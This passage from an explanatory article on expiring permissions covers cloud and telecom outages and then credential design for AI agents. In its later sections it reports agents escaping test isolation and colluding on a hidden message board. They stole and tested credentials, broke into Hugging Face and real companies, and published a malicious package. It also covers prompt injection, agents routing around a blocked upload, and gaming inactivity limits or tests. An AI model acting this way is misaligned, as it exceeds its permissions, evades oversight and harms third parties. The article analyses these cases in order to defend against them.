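| 04:14 | Engineers limit incoming work and begin restarting managers | 4 h 26 min |
| 05:28 | Every server has a lease again | 5 h 40 min |
| 10:36 | New machines receive their network settings without delay | 10 h 48 min |
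| 13:50 | New machines start normally, with no limits on requests | 14 h 2 min |

The leases took three hours longer to recover than the database. So many servers needed a lease at once that the managers could not finish the work before it timed out. The managers queued the failed attempts again and stopped making progress, which engineers call congestive collapse.

Here is an invented example of how a busy system can get stuck like this. Suppose a manager handles 100 requests a second and each request times out after 60 seconds. If 20,000 servers request leases at once, the manager grants 6,000 in the first minute. The other 14,000 requests time out, and those servers send new ones, which join the back of the queue. If a timed-out request takes as long to process as a valid one, the manager needs 140 seconds to clear the old requests. By then the new ones have timed out too, so it never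 grants another lease. If somebody empties the queue and admits only 100 requests a second, the manager finishes the remaining 14,000 in 140 seconds.

Amazon's engineers eventually did something similar. They had no established procedure for this failure and tried several other measures first. Restarting the managers emptied their queues, and limiting new work kept the queues short. But the delay had also created a backlog of network settings for new machines, which took another five hours to clear.

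Expiring credentials caused a separate problem in Redshift, Amazon's data-analysis service. If a machine in a Redshift cluster fails to refresh its credentials before they expire, an automatic process replaces the machine. That night the process couldn't start replacements because it depended on a service that other expired permissions had stopped. As a result, some clusters couldn't answer queries. According to AWS, staff finished restoring them at 04:05 on 21 October, more than 28 hours after the outage began.

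### The certificate in O2's network

The British mobile operator O2 lost its data services at 04:30 on 6 December 2018. According to *O2 network outage* (2019), a decision by the telecoms regulator Ofcom, the outage lasted almost 23 hours and affected all 25 million of O2's direct customers, as well as customers of other companies that use its network. ITPro's *O2 outage* gives a total of 32 million, which presumably includes those other companies' customers. Transport for London's timetable service and some NHS trusts also had trouble, according to Computing's *Ericsson apologises for O2 network outage* (2018).

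The cause was a certificate in software that keeps phones connected as they move around. Ericsson, the Swedish equipment maker that supplied the software, had hardcoded the certificate into the program, so the software failed when the certificate expired.

In Japan, SoftBank's 4G network went down nine minutes after O2's. TelecomTV's *Apology for mobile communication service troubles* (2018) reproduces SoftBank's statement that the software malfunctioned in all its Ericsson switching machines in Tokyo and Osaka. Having equipment in two cities protects a network against a fire or power cut in one, but not against an end date shared by every copy of the software. SoftBank recovered in under four and a half hours by going back to an older version. *Ericsson software glitch hits mobile services in Britain and Japan* reports that Ericsson told SoftBank the fault had hit operators in 11 countries.

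People soon notice when expiry wrongly blocks them, which is an advantage. O2's incident team was at work within 20 minutes, but finding a fix took about 12 hours, which Ofcom attributes to the unusual cause. O2 then restored service in stages to avoid overloading the network, much as Amazon's engineers later had to. Nobody had warned O2 that the hardcoded certificate was a risk. Ofcom found that O2 had not broken its obligations, since its tests of new software were not designed to catch this kind of error.

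Customers' existing machines kept running during Amazon's outage because the leases covered only changes, but when Ericsson's certificate expired, the phone network itself stopped working.

### Renewing early and at different times

The simplest protection is to renew well before the permission expires. If a holder renews after a fraction f of the time to live T, and the issuer fails just as a renewal is due, the holder can keep working for another (1 − f)T.

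Lease-CAP is a draft specification, not a W3C standard, for capabilities that lapse unless the holder keeps contacting the issuer. In it, Sirraya Labs recommends renewing a permission after about 80% of its lifetime. A 24-hour permission then has 4.8 hours left at renewal, enough to outlast the DynamoDB failure of 2 hours 37 minutes, but a thirty-minute permission has only six minutes. To survive that failure, a permission renewed at 80% has to last just over 13 hours. Renewing at the halfway point reduces this to 5 hours 14 minutes, but nearly any outage is still long compared with the leases that suit a single task.

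Early renewal also has drawbacks. Gray and Cheriton pointed out that it puts more load on the server, and that an idle workstation keeps renewing leases for files nobody is reading. Early renewal likewise keeps a permission active after its last use, when it should have lapsed.

If thousands of programs start together, they will also renew together unless each picks a slightly different time. Lease-CAP randomly shifts each renewal time by up to 10% in either direction. For a 24-hour permission, renewals then fall between 17.3 and 21.1 hours after issue. If 10,000 programs start at 09:00, the issuer receives an average of 0.7 requests a second over nearly four hours instead of 10,000 at once. This barely reduces safety, though a program that renews at the latest time has only 2.9 hours left if its renewal fails.

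Spreading renewals does not prevent a surge after an outage. Amazon's leases ran out gradually over two and a half hours, but the managers couldn't start restoring them until the database came back, so all the work arrived together. The issuer has to limit how much it accepts at once, and holders have to wait longer after each failed attempt. Sirraya Labs' sample code waits about 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds, then gives up. A team that copied it unchanged would lose its permissions in any outage that outlasted those waits, unless something else restarted the renewal. The random part of each wait is at most a tenth of its length, so programs that failed at the same moment would retry almost together.

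### Grace periods

A grace period gives a holder that missed its renewal extra time to renew. In Lease-CAP, a permission is active for its time to live (24 hours in the sample settings) and then "stale" for the grace period (five minutes). If a holder presents a stale permission, the verifier refuses the request but replies with the address for renewals and the time on its own clock, in case the holder's clock is wrong. The holder renews and tries again. After the grace period, it can't renew and needs a newly issued permission.

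This reduces safety only slightly, because nobody can use a stale permission. It also achieves less than the "seamless operation during temporary network partitions" that Sirraya Labs promises, because a holder that can't reach the issuer is still refused every time. The main benefit is that a holder a few minutes late can renew with one message instead of applying again. Letting holders use the permission during the grace period would keep work going, but it would amount to a longer time limit. A thirty-minute permission with ten usable minutes of grace lasts forty minutes, including for anyone who steals it.

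Chubby, Google's lock service, pauses work when a client's lease expires. A session normally has a 12-second lease. If it runs out before the client hears from the server, Chubby's software holds back the application's requests for up to 45 seconds and warns the application that its session is in jeopardy. The application can then pause safely and carry on if contact returns. Burrows explains that this lets sessions survive while Chubby chooses a new main server, which usually takes a few seconds but has taken 30.

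Chubby also stops the session clock while it has no main server, and the new main server extends every lease to the longest time the old one might have promised. As a result, a crashed program may keep a lock somewhat longer. If an issuer of permissions did the same, anyone holding a stolen credential that was still valid would also get the extra time.

### Decisions from before the failure

A verifier can also keep accepting an expired permission while the issuer is unreachable. Lease-CAP allows this as an optional offline mode. If L is the time of the last renewal, T the time to live, G the grace period, m a multiplier of at most 2 and D a maximum duration, offline use ends at

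the earlier of L + T + mG and L + D

The sample offline settings have a multiplier of 1.5 and a maximum of 48 hours. With the sample 24-hour permission and its five-minute grace period, offline use ends after 24 hours and 7.5 minutes, so the 48-hour limit never applies. Covering an outage as long as DynamoDB's would require a grace period of at least 1 hour 45 minutes.

Offline mode also gives an attacker a reason to cause an outage, because anyone who can cut the verifier off from the issuer gets the extra time. Sirraya Labs lists this as a threat. The issuer has to switch the mode on for each permission, the verifier has to log every use, and high-security systems should leave it off.

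Microsoft relies on earlier decisions much more heavily. Since 2021 it has had a backup login system that takes over when the main one fails. According to Microsoft's *Backup authentication system*, people can keep using an application if they logged in to it from the same device within the last three days. Microsoft's *Resilience defaults* explains that if a session expires during the outage, the backup issues a new access token as long as the user passed all the required checks when the session began.

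Suppose an employee last logs in on Monday, an administrator removes the role that lets them manage applications on Tuesday, and the login system fails on Wednesday. The backup system applies any policy that depends on that role as if the employee still had it. It also can't make fresh checks of certificate revocation lists, but it does refuse anyone who has had a revocation event, such as a password change, since their last login.

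Companies can turn off the use of old access decisions for particular policies. Microsoft's *Advancing service resilience in Azure Active Directory with its backup authentication service* warns that an outage may then lock out the people those policies cover. The choice should depend on the possible harm. For example, a company might let staff read their mail based on an old decision but require a new one before anyone can deploy software.

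### Halfway through a database change

A renewal can also fail, or not happen, while a task is half done. Suppose the new version of checkout needs the order records in a different format, and the coding agent's lease, which ends at 14:30, also covers converting them. The agent starts converting the 2 million orders at 14:10. It converts 1,000 a second through a stream of small requests, so the job needs 33 minutes and 20 seconds. At 14:30, with 1.2 million orders converted, the database rejects the next request. Neither version of checkout can now read all the orders, so customers are worse off than if the agent had never started.

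If the agent had sent the whole conversion as one command at 14:10, the database would have checked the lease once and finished at about 14:43. The records would all match, but the database would have kept changing them for 13 minutes after the lease expired. Checking at each use therefore limits when an action may start but not how long it may run.

The agent could refuse to start. At 14:10 it has 20 minutes left and the job takes 33, so it should ask for a longer lease first. Asking adds no exposure if the issuer refuses, but this approach depends on a good estimate. An agent that expected the conversion to take 15 minutes would have started and failed in the same way. The company can get a better estimate by timing the conversion on a copy of the database, and it can also require a margin, for instance that the time left be at least twice the estimate.

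Saving progress at safe points is more reliable. The agent converts 10,000 orders at a time, and the database applies each batch completely or not at all. When the lease ends, the agent loses at most ten seconds of work, and the holder of a new lease can continue from the last finished batch. Checkout has to read both formats for the shop to keep working in the meantime, so a developer has to prepare for the interruption.

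Chubby guarantees that once a request on an open file fails because the session has expired, every later request through the same handle will fail too. Burrows notes that an outage can therefore cut off only the end of a series of steps and can't remove one from the middle. A program can write "conversion complete" last, so that anyone who doesn't find that mark knows the job is unfinished.

When a change has no safe stopping point, the issuer can add a second, narrower permission that begins when the main one ends and allows the agent only to finish or undo that change. Converting the orders takes 33.3 minutes. If undoing an order takes as long as converting it, then after *x* minutes of work the agent needs *x* minutes to undo the job or 33.3 − *x* minutes to finish it. The shorter of these is never more than half the job, so 17 extra minutes are always enough to do one or the other. At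 14:30, after 20 minutes of work, the agent needs 20 minutes to undo the job or 13 minutes and 20 seconds to finish it.

This option reduces safety somewhat. A thief who holds the second permission can't deploy anything new, but could undo a good change and bring back the bug it fixed. Finishing the deployment may also be wrong if the original permission ended because the developer found a fault in the new version. Then only the right to undo should remain, and it may have to last as long as the work already done took. If the agent is the problem, it should keep neither right. It is safer for the deployment system to hold the clean-up permission and carry out a procedure the developer approved beforehand.

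### The pull towards long lifetimes

Operators can avoid most of these problems by making permissions last longer, and they are under steady pressure to do so. An outage happens on a known date and costs money that can be counted. ITPro reported that O2 would seek tens of millions of pounds from Ericsson over one, whereas a token that lasts a year too long does no harm until somebody steals it. In the Storm-0558 case, Microsoft had stopped replacing its signing keys by hand after an outage.

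Heavy load is another reason to lengthen leases. In one snapshot of a Chubby installation, 93% of all requests were renewals. With 22,000 clients connected directly and a 12-second lease, the server has to answer about 1,800 renewals a second. When it is overloaded, it may extend the leases to around 60 seconds, which cuts the rate to about 370 a second. Load also led the Andrew file system to replace constant checks with leases that never expire.

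When renewals sometimes fail, the formula for the best length of a permission can favor much longer permissions. In the earlier example, the best length was one hour with a renewal cost of $0.50 and a perfect check. If one renewal in 10,000 fails and stops $50,000 worth of work, each renewal costs $5 more on average, and the best length rises to 3.3 hours. If better engineering reduces the failures to one in a million, the extra cost is $0.05 and the best length is 63 minutes. A company that wants short permissions therefore has to spend money on making renewal reliable.

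Renewal should not depend on the services it keeps running, or on a repair process that needs them. Google, for example, stores Chubby's backups in a different building, partly because a file system in the same building might need Chubby to start. Staff also need to practice recovery. AWS says it is building tests for the recovery of server leases. It also says that the system that distributes network settings will limit incoming work based on the length of its queue. Ofcom now expects operators to get assurances from their suppliers about how the suppliers manage certificates, and asks operators how they handle expiry.

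Automatic renewal removes the interruptions too, but if the issuer always agrees, the permission is in effect a sliding window without a cap. Lease-CAP's suggested settings cap a permission's lifetime at 14 days for financial transactions and 30 days for a web application. A program can renew the permission by itself until then, after which the issuer has to grant a new one. The cap can itself cause an outage if the person who must approve the new permission first learns it is needed when the old one expires. The issuer should ask for approval several days before that, and raise an alarm at the first failed renewal, while the old permission still works.

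## Giving AI agents expiring permissions

Giving a lease to an AI agent is more awkward than giving one to a backup script or an employee, and this affects how the agent's permission should end and who should be able to renew it.

### What makes an agent different

A payroll program makes mostly the same requests every month, and an engineer can read its code to see which permissions it needs. An AI agent chooses its requests while it works, so two runs of the same task may need different files. According to NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post on identity for AI agents, an agent with a broad instruction may try unexpected routes to its goal. Even with narrow permissions, it may exploit a weakness or use a forgotten credential it finds on the way.

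Agents also take instructions from what they read, such as the bug report with a hidden command to delete checkout. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The attacker doesn't need to steal a credential, because the agent sends the harmful request with its own valid credential.

Surapani and colleagues point out that a request may involve four parties. In the checkout example, a developer asks for the deployment, the model chooses the commands, the software around the model holds the credential, and the deployment system receives the request. A valid credential therefore doesn't show that the developer wanted that particular command.

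An agent can work through the night and start sub-agents that need their own permissions. If the developer logs out at 18:00, the company needs a rule for whether the agent's permission ends then, continues, or continues only with someone else's approval.

An inactivity limit is a poor way to decide when an agent should lose its permission. An agent stuck in a loop keeps its permission because it keeps making requests, while one that waits forty minutes for tests to finish loses it in the middle of useful work. An agent that gets an inactivity error may also figure out that it can prevent the error by sending a small request every few minutes.

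An agent can also change while its name and credentials stay the same. The company may replace the model or add a tool, and some agents rewrite their own instructions and memory as they work. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) argues that permission for the old version should not automatically carry over to the new one.

### One permission from the task to the log

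Suppose the company runs its coding agent inside a harness, the software that passes the model's requests to tools and returns the results. Within the harness, a separate program called a broker, which the model can't read or change, holds the agent's credentials. The cycle below combines parts of several current proposals.

At 14:00 the developer picks a template called "deploy one service" and enters "checkout" as the service and 4.2 as the version. In Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, a design published by the network company Cloudflare, a person or an authorised system defines such a template once for each kind of task, and the agent can't negotiate a wider one later. The main danger at this step is letting the agent fill in the form, because an attacker could choose the service by writing a bug report that the agent copies the details from.

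The credential service then limits the permission to what the template, the developer's rights and the agent's rights all allow, and applies any further rules from the team that owns checkout. If the template covers deploying, reading logs and restarting, but the developer may not restart services, the agent can only deploy and read logs. No model takes part in this decision. But if a template is too broad, every task that uses it may get too much access, so templates probably need more review than individual tasks.

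The developer reads the permission in plain language and approves it. In *Agent Authenticator*, Ganesan (2026) has the developer sign the permission with a passkey and calls the signed version a mandate. A passkey is a login method in which a device holds a secret key and its owner confirms each use, for example with a fingerprint. The developer may still sign without reading. Silverlock would skip this approval for routine tasks, since somebody has already approved the template.

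Next, the credential service issues a credential that expires at 14:30 and works only with a key that the broker holds. DPoP, an existing standard for tying credentials to a key, has the holder sign the method and address of each request but not its contents. The broker therefore has to finalize the complete request before checking it, then send exactly that request. Otherwise something could replace version 4.2 with another version after the check.

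To deploy, the model sends a request to the broker, which checks it, adds the proof and returns only the result. The secret never enters the model's context (the text the model works from), so hidden instructions can't make the model reveal it. Project Navi's proposal to NIST similarly separates an untrusted agent, a hardened broker and a privileged runner into three containers. In Ganesan's design, the harness takes each service's address from the live network connection, not from the model. If an attacker tricks the agent into contacting the wrong server, the agent has no credential for that server.

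Hiding the secret doesn't stop the agent from misusing it, because the broker carries out any request that fits the permission. Malware on the developer's laptop might also send the broker signing requests. Ganesan's equivalent of the broker signs only for programs it started, but most desktop operating systems can't prove which program sent a request.

At 14:30 the deployment system starts refusing the credential. An agent may look for a way around the refusal. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case inside Anthropic, the AI company that makes the coding agent Claude Code. After failing to upload a report to an internal drive, the agent tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but an automatic check blocked the attempt. The checkout agent might similarly find the old standing key in a configuration file and carry on after 14:30, so the company has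 to cancel that key when it introduces leases.

If corrections remain, the broker requests more time at 14:25, while the lease is still valid. Under Silverlock's rules, renewal can't restore a right that the agent has lost or extend the task beyond its maximum lifetime. If that maximum is one hour, a renewal can extend the agent's access to 15:00, after which the developer has to authorise a new task. The credential service can enforce those limits by itself, but a person or a rule still has to determine whether the agent should continue.

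The broker, the credential service and the deployment system write to the log, but the model does not. Each entry links an action to the task and the developer, and the log includes refused actions as well as successful ones. In Ganesan's version, each entry also depends on a digest of the previous one, so removing an entry breaks the chain. Every signed request includes the latest digest, so outside services receive a copy of it. An administrator can still switch off the recording, but this leaves a gap. The log also misses anything that bypasses the broker.

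Silverlock uses the log to improve the templates. It proposes removing rights that successful runs never use and adding rights whose refusal keeps causing legitimate tasks to fail. A person decides whether to accept each proposal, and changes apply only to later tasks. Repeated refusals by themselves are weak evidence that a right is needed, since an attacker can repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine. An unused right may also exist for a rare emergency.

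### Four current designs

Many agents use a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to connect to tools and data. *Authorization* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) sets out the current permission rules, which date from July. The table compares these rules with Silverlock's and Ganesan's designs and with Shajari's, which he calls assurance-conditioned continuous authorisation.

| Design | What the permission depends on | How it ends | Who renews it | Status |
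|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silverlock's Agent Access Model | One run of a task, and a key in the harness | When the task ends, or at its maximum lifetime | The issuer, up to that maximum | Proposed |
| Ganesan's Agent Authenticator | One agent, one service, a hardware key and a signed mandate | At the mandate's expiry or on revocation; in the cloud, after one task | The person, by signing a new mandate | Proposed |
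| Shajari's continuous authorisation | Current evidence that the agent is fit for the work | When the evidence no longer supports it | The system, within a ceiling that a person sets | Tested in simulated trading |
| Model Context Protocol | One server and a set of scopes | At the token's expiry | The authorization server, if it issues refresh tokens | In use, but optional |

The designs differ most on whether an agent's permissions can grow while it works. In MCP they can. If an agent with permission to read files tries to write one, the server refuses and names the missing permission. The agent's software should then request a new token for both reading and writing, so that the agent keeps the right to read. If the agent later needs to delete a file, its software requests all three rights. The authorization server can refuse any of these requests, but the procedure doesn't remove the right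 to write once the agent has finished writing, so by the end of a long task the agent may hold every right it has needed.

Silverlock allows only the opposite. In his example, an agent compares a payment company's report with two ledgers every night and may also contact the company's support desk. When the agent fetches the confidential report, the harness withholds it from the model until every enforcement point has confirmed that the route to the support desk is closed. If a ledger entry contains hidden instructions to attach the account history to a support case, the agent can no longer follow them. However, legitimate work that needs the support desk must restart as a new task, and a crude rule will block a lot of harmless work.

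Shajari's design lets the system reduce a permission and later restore it. A trading agent may have passed tests that assumed calm markets. If prices swing wildly, those tests no longer apply, so the system can lower the agent's trading limit even though the agent itself hasn't changed. Each change in the agent's authority raises a version number. Suppose the system approves and queues an order under version 41, then lowers the limit, which raises the version to 42. A check just before the order goes out rejects it, much as a fencing token stops a late write. When conditions change suddenly, this is stricter than an expiry time, but the company has to know which evidence each permission rests on.

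In Ganesan's design, the mandate stays the same, but the developer can list actions that need approval every time. The developer signs each of these actions separately, and the agent can't reuse a signature for another action.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) leaves the length of a permission mostly to the authorization server. Its *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) recommends short-lived access tokens but doesn't specify a lifetime. For apps that can't store a secret, it requires rotation of refresh tokens. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the July revision clarified the use of refresh tokens because agents' tasks can last a long time and need more rights as they go. MCP's *2207 oidc refresh token guidance* lets the server assess the risk before issuing a refresh token, since an app's description of itself may be false. As with other OAuth tokens, an app can keep renewing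 its access indefinitely unless the server sets a limit.

A long-lived token can also remain valid after the user has left. In an example from WorkOS's *MCP* (2026), a user connects an agent to a server and gives the agent administrator rights. Three hours later, the agent calls a tool that deletes the production database. The token still works, and the server has no standard way to check whether the user is still there.

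MCP is the only one of the four in wide use. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools created in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026. But many of these tools may not follow MCP's permission rules. Ganesan cites a 2025 analysis by Astrix Security of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, in which 53% relied on fixed keys or personal access tokens and only 8.5% used OAuth. OAuth's share may have risen since then.

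The evidence for the other designs is thin. Shajari ran controlled scenarios with a simulated stockbroker and doesn't claim the results apply elsewhere. Ganesan has not built a full version and reports no measurements. Silverlock offers a reference architecture with no test results, though existing standards already cover its short-lived, key-bound credentials. He also doubts that anyone can yet fully control an agent that several people share. If Alice is allowed to see revenue figures and Bob isn't, the agent might use something it read for Alice to answer Bob.

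A company can start without a complete design by using a few standard kinds of lease. *Give Agents Capability Leases, Not Root Access*, a post on a personal blog, suggests one that allows only reading, one that allows drafting but not publishing, and one that allows limited changes to a single system. Access to anything sensitive needs a person's approval. These leases are less precise than permissions derived for each task, but a small team could probably maintain them.

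Official guidance is still at an early stage. In a February concept paper, NIST (2026) asked how organisations use agents and which standards they follow. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports more than 600 formal responses. *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project page of NCCoE, the NIST centre responsible, offers a summary of the comments and invites more, but has no finished guideline. Meanwhile, NIST advises giving short-lived agents equally short-lived credentials, and says companies can already use standards such as OAuth to issue narrow tokens for a single service.

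### People who approve almost everything

Asking a person before each renewal is less safe than it looks, because people get used to saying yes. Claude Code originally asked its users before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users tired of this and stopped paying close attention.

Anthropic later reported that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of these prompts are probably for harmless commands, so the rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. A controlled study gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company, which replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6%). The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

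A classifier, a model that checks each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers refused six of the 116 that it let through. Requiring approval from both the classifier and a tester would have raised the number of blocked commands only from 937 to 943. A person who saw fewer prompts might do better, since the testers had to judge every one.

The study has limits. The testers worked in a test environment and not on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful, and Anthropic published the results to explain why it was making the classifier the default in its own product. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which would include deploying checkout.

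If the people who approve renewals caught problems as rarely as the testers caught dangerous commands, the formula for exposure with an imperfect check would give a thirty-minute lease a mean exposure of about 3 hours 26 minutes. At the 5% catch rate for tired testers, it would be 9 hours 45 minutes. Anthropic's study covered commands, not renewals, so these figures are only a rough guide. Renewals may well be harder to judge, because the approver sees only a request for another half hour, not a dangerous command.

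People also grant standing access when they tire of permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic counts 5% who allow any shell command and another 43% whose rules allow any program in a language such as Python, which gives nearly as much access. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. If a company makes its developers approve a renewal every ten minutes, they may permanently disable the requests.

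People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Many of the rejected plans may be bad rather than dangerous, but users have at least read them. Silverlock argues that "an approval that is always granted is not a control," so human approval should be saved for larger decisions like these.

The developer could therefore make most of the decision at 14:00, when approving the task. For example, the lease could end at 14:30 but allow one automatic extension to 15:00 if checkout's tests pass and the broker hasn't refused any requests. An agent working at night could then finish a slightly late job without waking anyone. If the conditions aren't met, the lease ends and the work waits until somebody is available.

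### Evidence for a renewal

Suppose the agent asks for an extension at 14:25 and says that it still has to make two small corrections, or some customers will pay twice. This may be true, but the agent may also have misread a log, or an attacker may have planted the story in a file the agent read. The developer can't tell which from the message, because a language model can write a convincing explanation in all three cases.

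The decision should therefore rest on records that the agent didn't write. Silverlock lets a model's report supplement these records but not replace them, because an attacker can use the same text to influence both the report and the agent's actions. Santos-Grueiro's PORTICO similarly ignores the model's claim that a subtask is complete.

For the checkout lease, the company could collect the following:

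| Question | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|
| Is the task still open? | The bug's status in the issue tracker |
| Is the agent making progress? | Successful deployments and test results since the last grant |
| Has it tried to exceed its permission? | Refused requests in the broker's log |
| Is it still the agent that the developer approved? | The harness's record of the model, instructions and tools |
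| Has it read text from strangers? | The broker's record of files and web pages |
| Does the developer still have the right to approve this? | The login system, after a fresh login |

The agent must not be able to change any of these sources. If it can edit the tests, a pass proves very little. If it can reopen the bug in the issue tracker, it can keep its own task open forever. Even good evidence needs some interpretation, since ten refused requests could mean the agent is probing for a way out or the template left out something the agent needed.

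SpruceID, which makes digital identity software, told NIST that a request for more permission should make sense to somebody who hasn't followed the agent's work. The broker could write the request itself from fixed fields. The request might show that the agent has deployed checkout three times since 14:00, all tests passed, the broker refused nothing, and the agent is requesting fifteen more minutes for one more deployment. The agent's explanation can appear underneath, labeled as the agent's own.

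If the log instead shows forty deployments and two attempts to open the customer database, the developer should refuse to extend the lease, however good the agent's explanation is. If nobody answers the request by 14:30, the lease should end as planned, because otherwise an agent could get more time by asking while the developer is at lunch.

An agent that can't get an extension may also ask the developer for a password. MCP's elicitation feature lets the other side of a connection ask the user for information, and NIST warns that an agent could use such requests to collect credentials. MCP's guidance advises against using the feature for sensitive information. If the developer types the password anyway, the agent can use it after the lease expires.

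## What expiring permissions cannot prevent

In 2026, AI agents entered the systems of several real organisations, mostly with access nobody had meant to give them. The cases below happened during cybersecurity tests, which developers use to measure how well a model can break into computers. The developers had switched off some of the usual safeguards and intended the agents to attack only practice targets.

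### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. In July, OpenAI models got past the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

OpenAI had given the agents one shared credential, for an internal service that supplied software packages. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents used this access from May to leave one another notes, without exploiting any flaw, and the notes became a message board. In late June, agents exploited a flaw in the service to create administrator tokens and accounts. On 10 July, an agent found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset on Hugging Face, checked that the accounts could make changes there, and posted the credentials on the message board.

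A time limit on the shared credential would probably have made little difference, because the credential had to work while the tests ran. On 5 July, after agents had overloaded the package service, OpenAI took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. New test runs no longer received the shared credential. But by 8 July agents had reached the internet and started another message board in the rebuilt service. The next day that service issued anonymous access tokens that lasted a year. On 13 July agents stole the key that signed the service's tokens and made their own administrator token.

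Narrower scopes on the 14 credentials the agents found might have blocked the attack, at least by the route they took. On 11 July an agent, presumably using one of the 14, uploaded a malicious dataset that made a Hugging Face server disclose credentials for the live site. A credential limited to reading datasets would not have allowed the upload. Narrow scope did restrict one agent that took a server's temporary credentials, which let it read information about that server but not the secrets stored in the wider system. Other agents reached such secrets with different credentials.

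### A budget for each agent, or for all of them

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. METR, which evaluates AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack.

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions, roughly 25 for each of the 700 agents. A budget of fifty actions per agent would have allowed 35,000, so it might have stopped only the busiest agents. The average is rough because some agents did far more than others and Hugging Face could not recover every action. Only a budget shared by the whole test would have limited the total. Even then, something would have had to count actions that the agents took with other people's credentials on another company's servers.

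The end of an agent's run works much like an expiry. Around the start of 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all the attack's central coordinators that METR had identified. METR does not know why. Activity against Hugging Face then fell, partly because the attack had done little to help the agents with their tests. But other agents could still use the stolen credentials and the message board, and the attack continued into 13 July.

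Some agents also set up triggers to send information to the message board after their own runs ended. Others persuaded agents with little budget left to try experiments that could ruin those agents' own tasks. This is a drawback of any budget an agent can see, because an agent close to its limit has less to lose.

Smaller budgets would probably still have helped. OpenAI found that the longer it let an agent work, the more likely the agent was to join the message board. It had given some agents far larger reasoning budgets than its customers get, to measure the most the models could do. Many of the agents had no legitimate way to finish their tasks. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

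### Anthropic's incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that three of the company's models had entered the systems of three organisations. The prompts said the models had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that supplied the test environments, had left a connection open. The prompts also set no limits on where the models could look for the hidden information they had to retrieve.

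In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 registered an account with PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and published a malicious package. It was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the system was real.

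In a later assessment, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it could not abort its task. Across the four incidents, the runs involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. A one-hour limit on every run might have prevented some of the damage, but it would also have made it impossible to test long attacks.

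*From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) collects press statements reporting that Google's Gemini entered three organisations' systems in another Irregular test, in May. Gemini guessed a password in one case and found publicly exposed credentials in the other two. Google said the model stopped each time, but it had already gained access. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, has also reported an incident involving Mythos 5. Anthropic's assessment omits that incident, so it does not establish how the model got access or which limit would have helped.

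Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic tested what other permissions would have done, so the last three columns of this table are judgements.

| Access | Origin | Narrower scope | Fixed expiry | Action budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's package service | Granted | Little difference, because permission to install packages was enough to leave messages | Little difference | Shorter incident, if all agents shared the budget |
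| Hugging Face users' credentials | Found | This route blocked | Depends on their age, which OpenAI does not give | Little difference if each agent had its own |
| Administrator tokens for the package service | Created | No difference | No difference once agents had the signing key | No difference |
| The company Opus 4.7 attacked | Found | Attack blocked, if the network enforced the scope | No difference where no credential was needed | Unclear |
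| PyPI and the security company | Account created, credentials found | Upload blocked, if the network enforced the scope | Little difference, because the harm took about an hour | Little difference, because one upload was enough |
| The company the research model attacked | Found | Attack blocked, if the network enforced the scope | Unclear | Scan cut short |

### Other people's credentials

A lease on the agent's own permission limits only what the systems that check the lease will accept. It has no effect on a stranger's token at another company. So in most of these incidents, the expiry time that mattered was the one on someone else's credential, if it had one.

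Models sometimes look for credentials without being told to. Anthropic says that Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, used low-level access to a computer's running programs to search for users' credentials. An agent that searches the internet can also find leaked credentials that still work, including ones their owners forgot years ago.

The number of leaked credentials that work at any time depends on how long each one lasts. Suppose a website's users accidentally publish ten new tokens a day and nobody notices. At any time, 3,650 leaked tokens work if each lasts a year, 70 if each lasts a week, and ten if each lasts a day. If tokens never expire, the number keeps growing. OpenAI's agents found six exposed Hugging Face tokens on 26 May, before they found the 14 in July.

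These have to be fixed windows. The agent that found the 14 credentials tested them before sharing them. Under a sliding window, those tests would have extended the credentials, and 700 agents could then have easily kept them valid.

Short lifetimes don't help much against a fresh leak. The agent discovered the 14 credentials about 19 hours before the first disclosure of Hugging Face's own credentials, so a one-day token published that morning could still have worked. Hugging Face had replaced two of the stolen credentials by the time OpenAI contacted it on 20 July, a week after the main intrusion.

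A company that runs agents cannot set the end time on strangers' tokens, but it can stop its agents from using them. Raftari recommends refusing any credential that the run isn't approved to use, and confirming the target's identity before the agent logs in. A broker that attaches credentials to the agent's requests, as in the checkout example, could also reject requests that already contain one. This would work only if the agent had no other route to the internet.

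### Harm during and after the window

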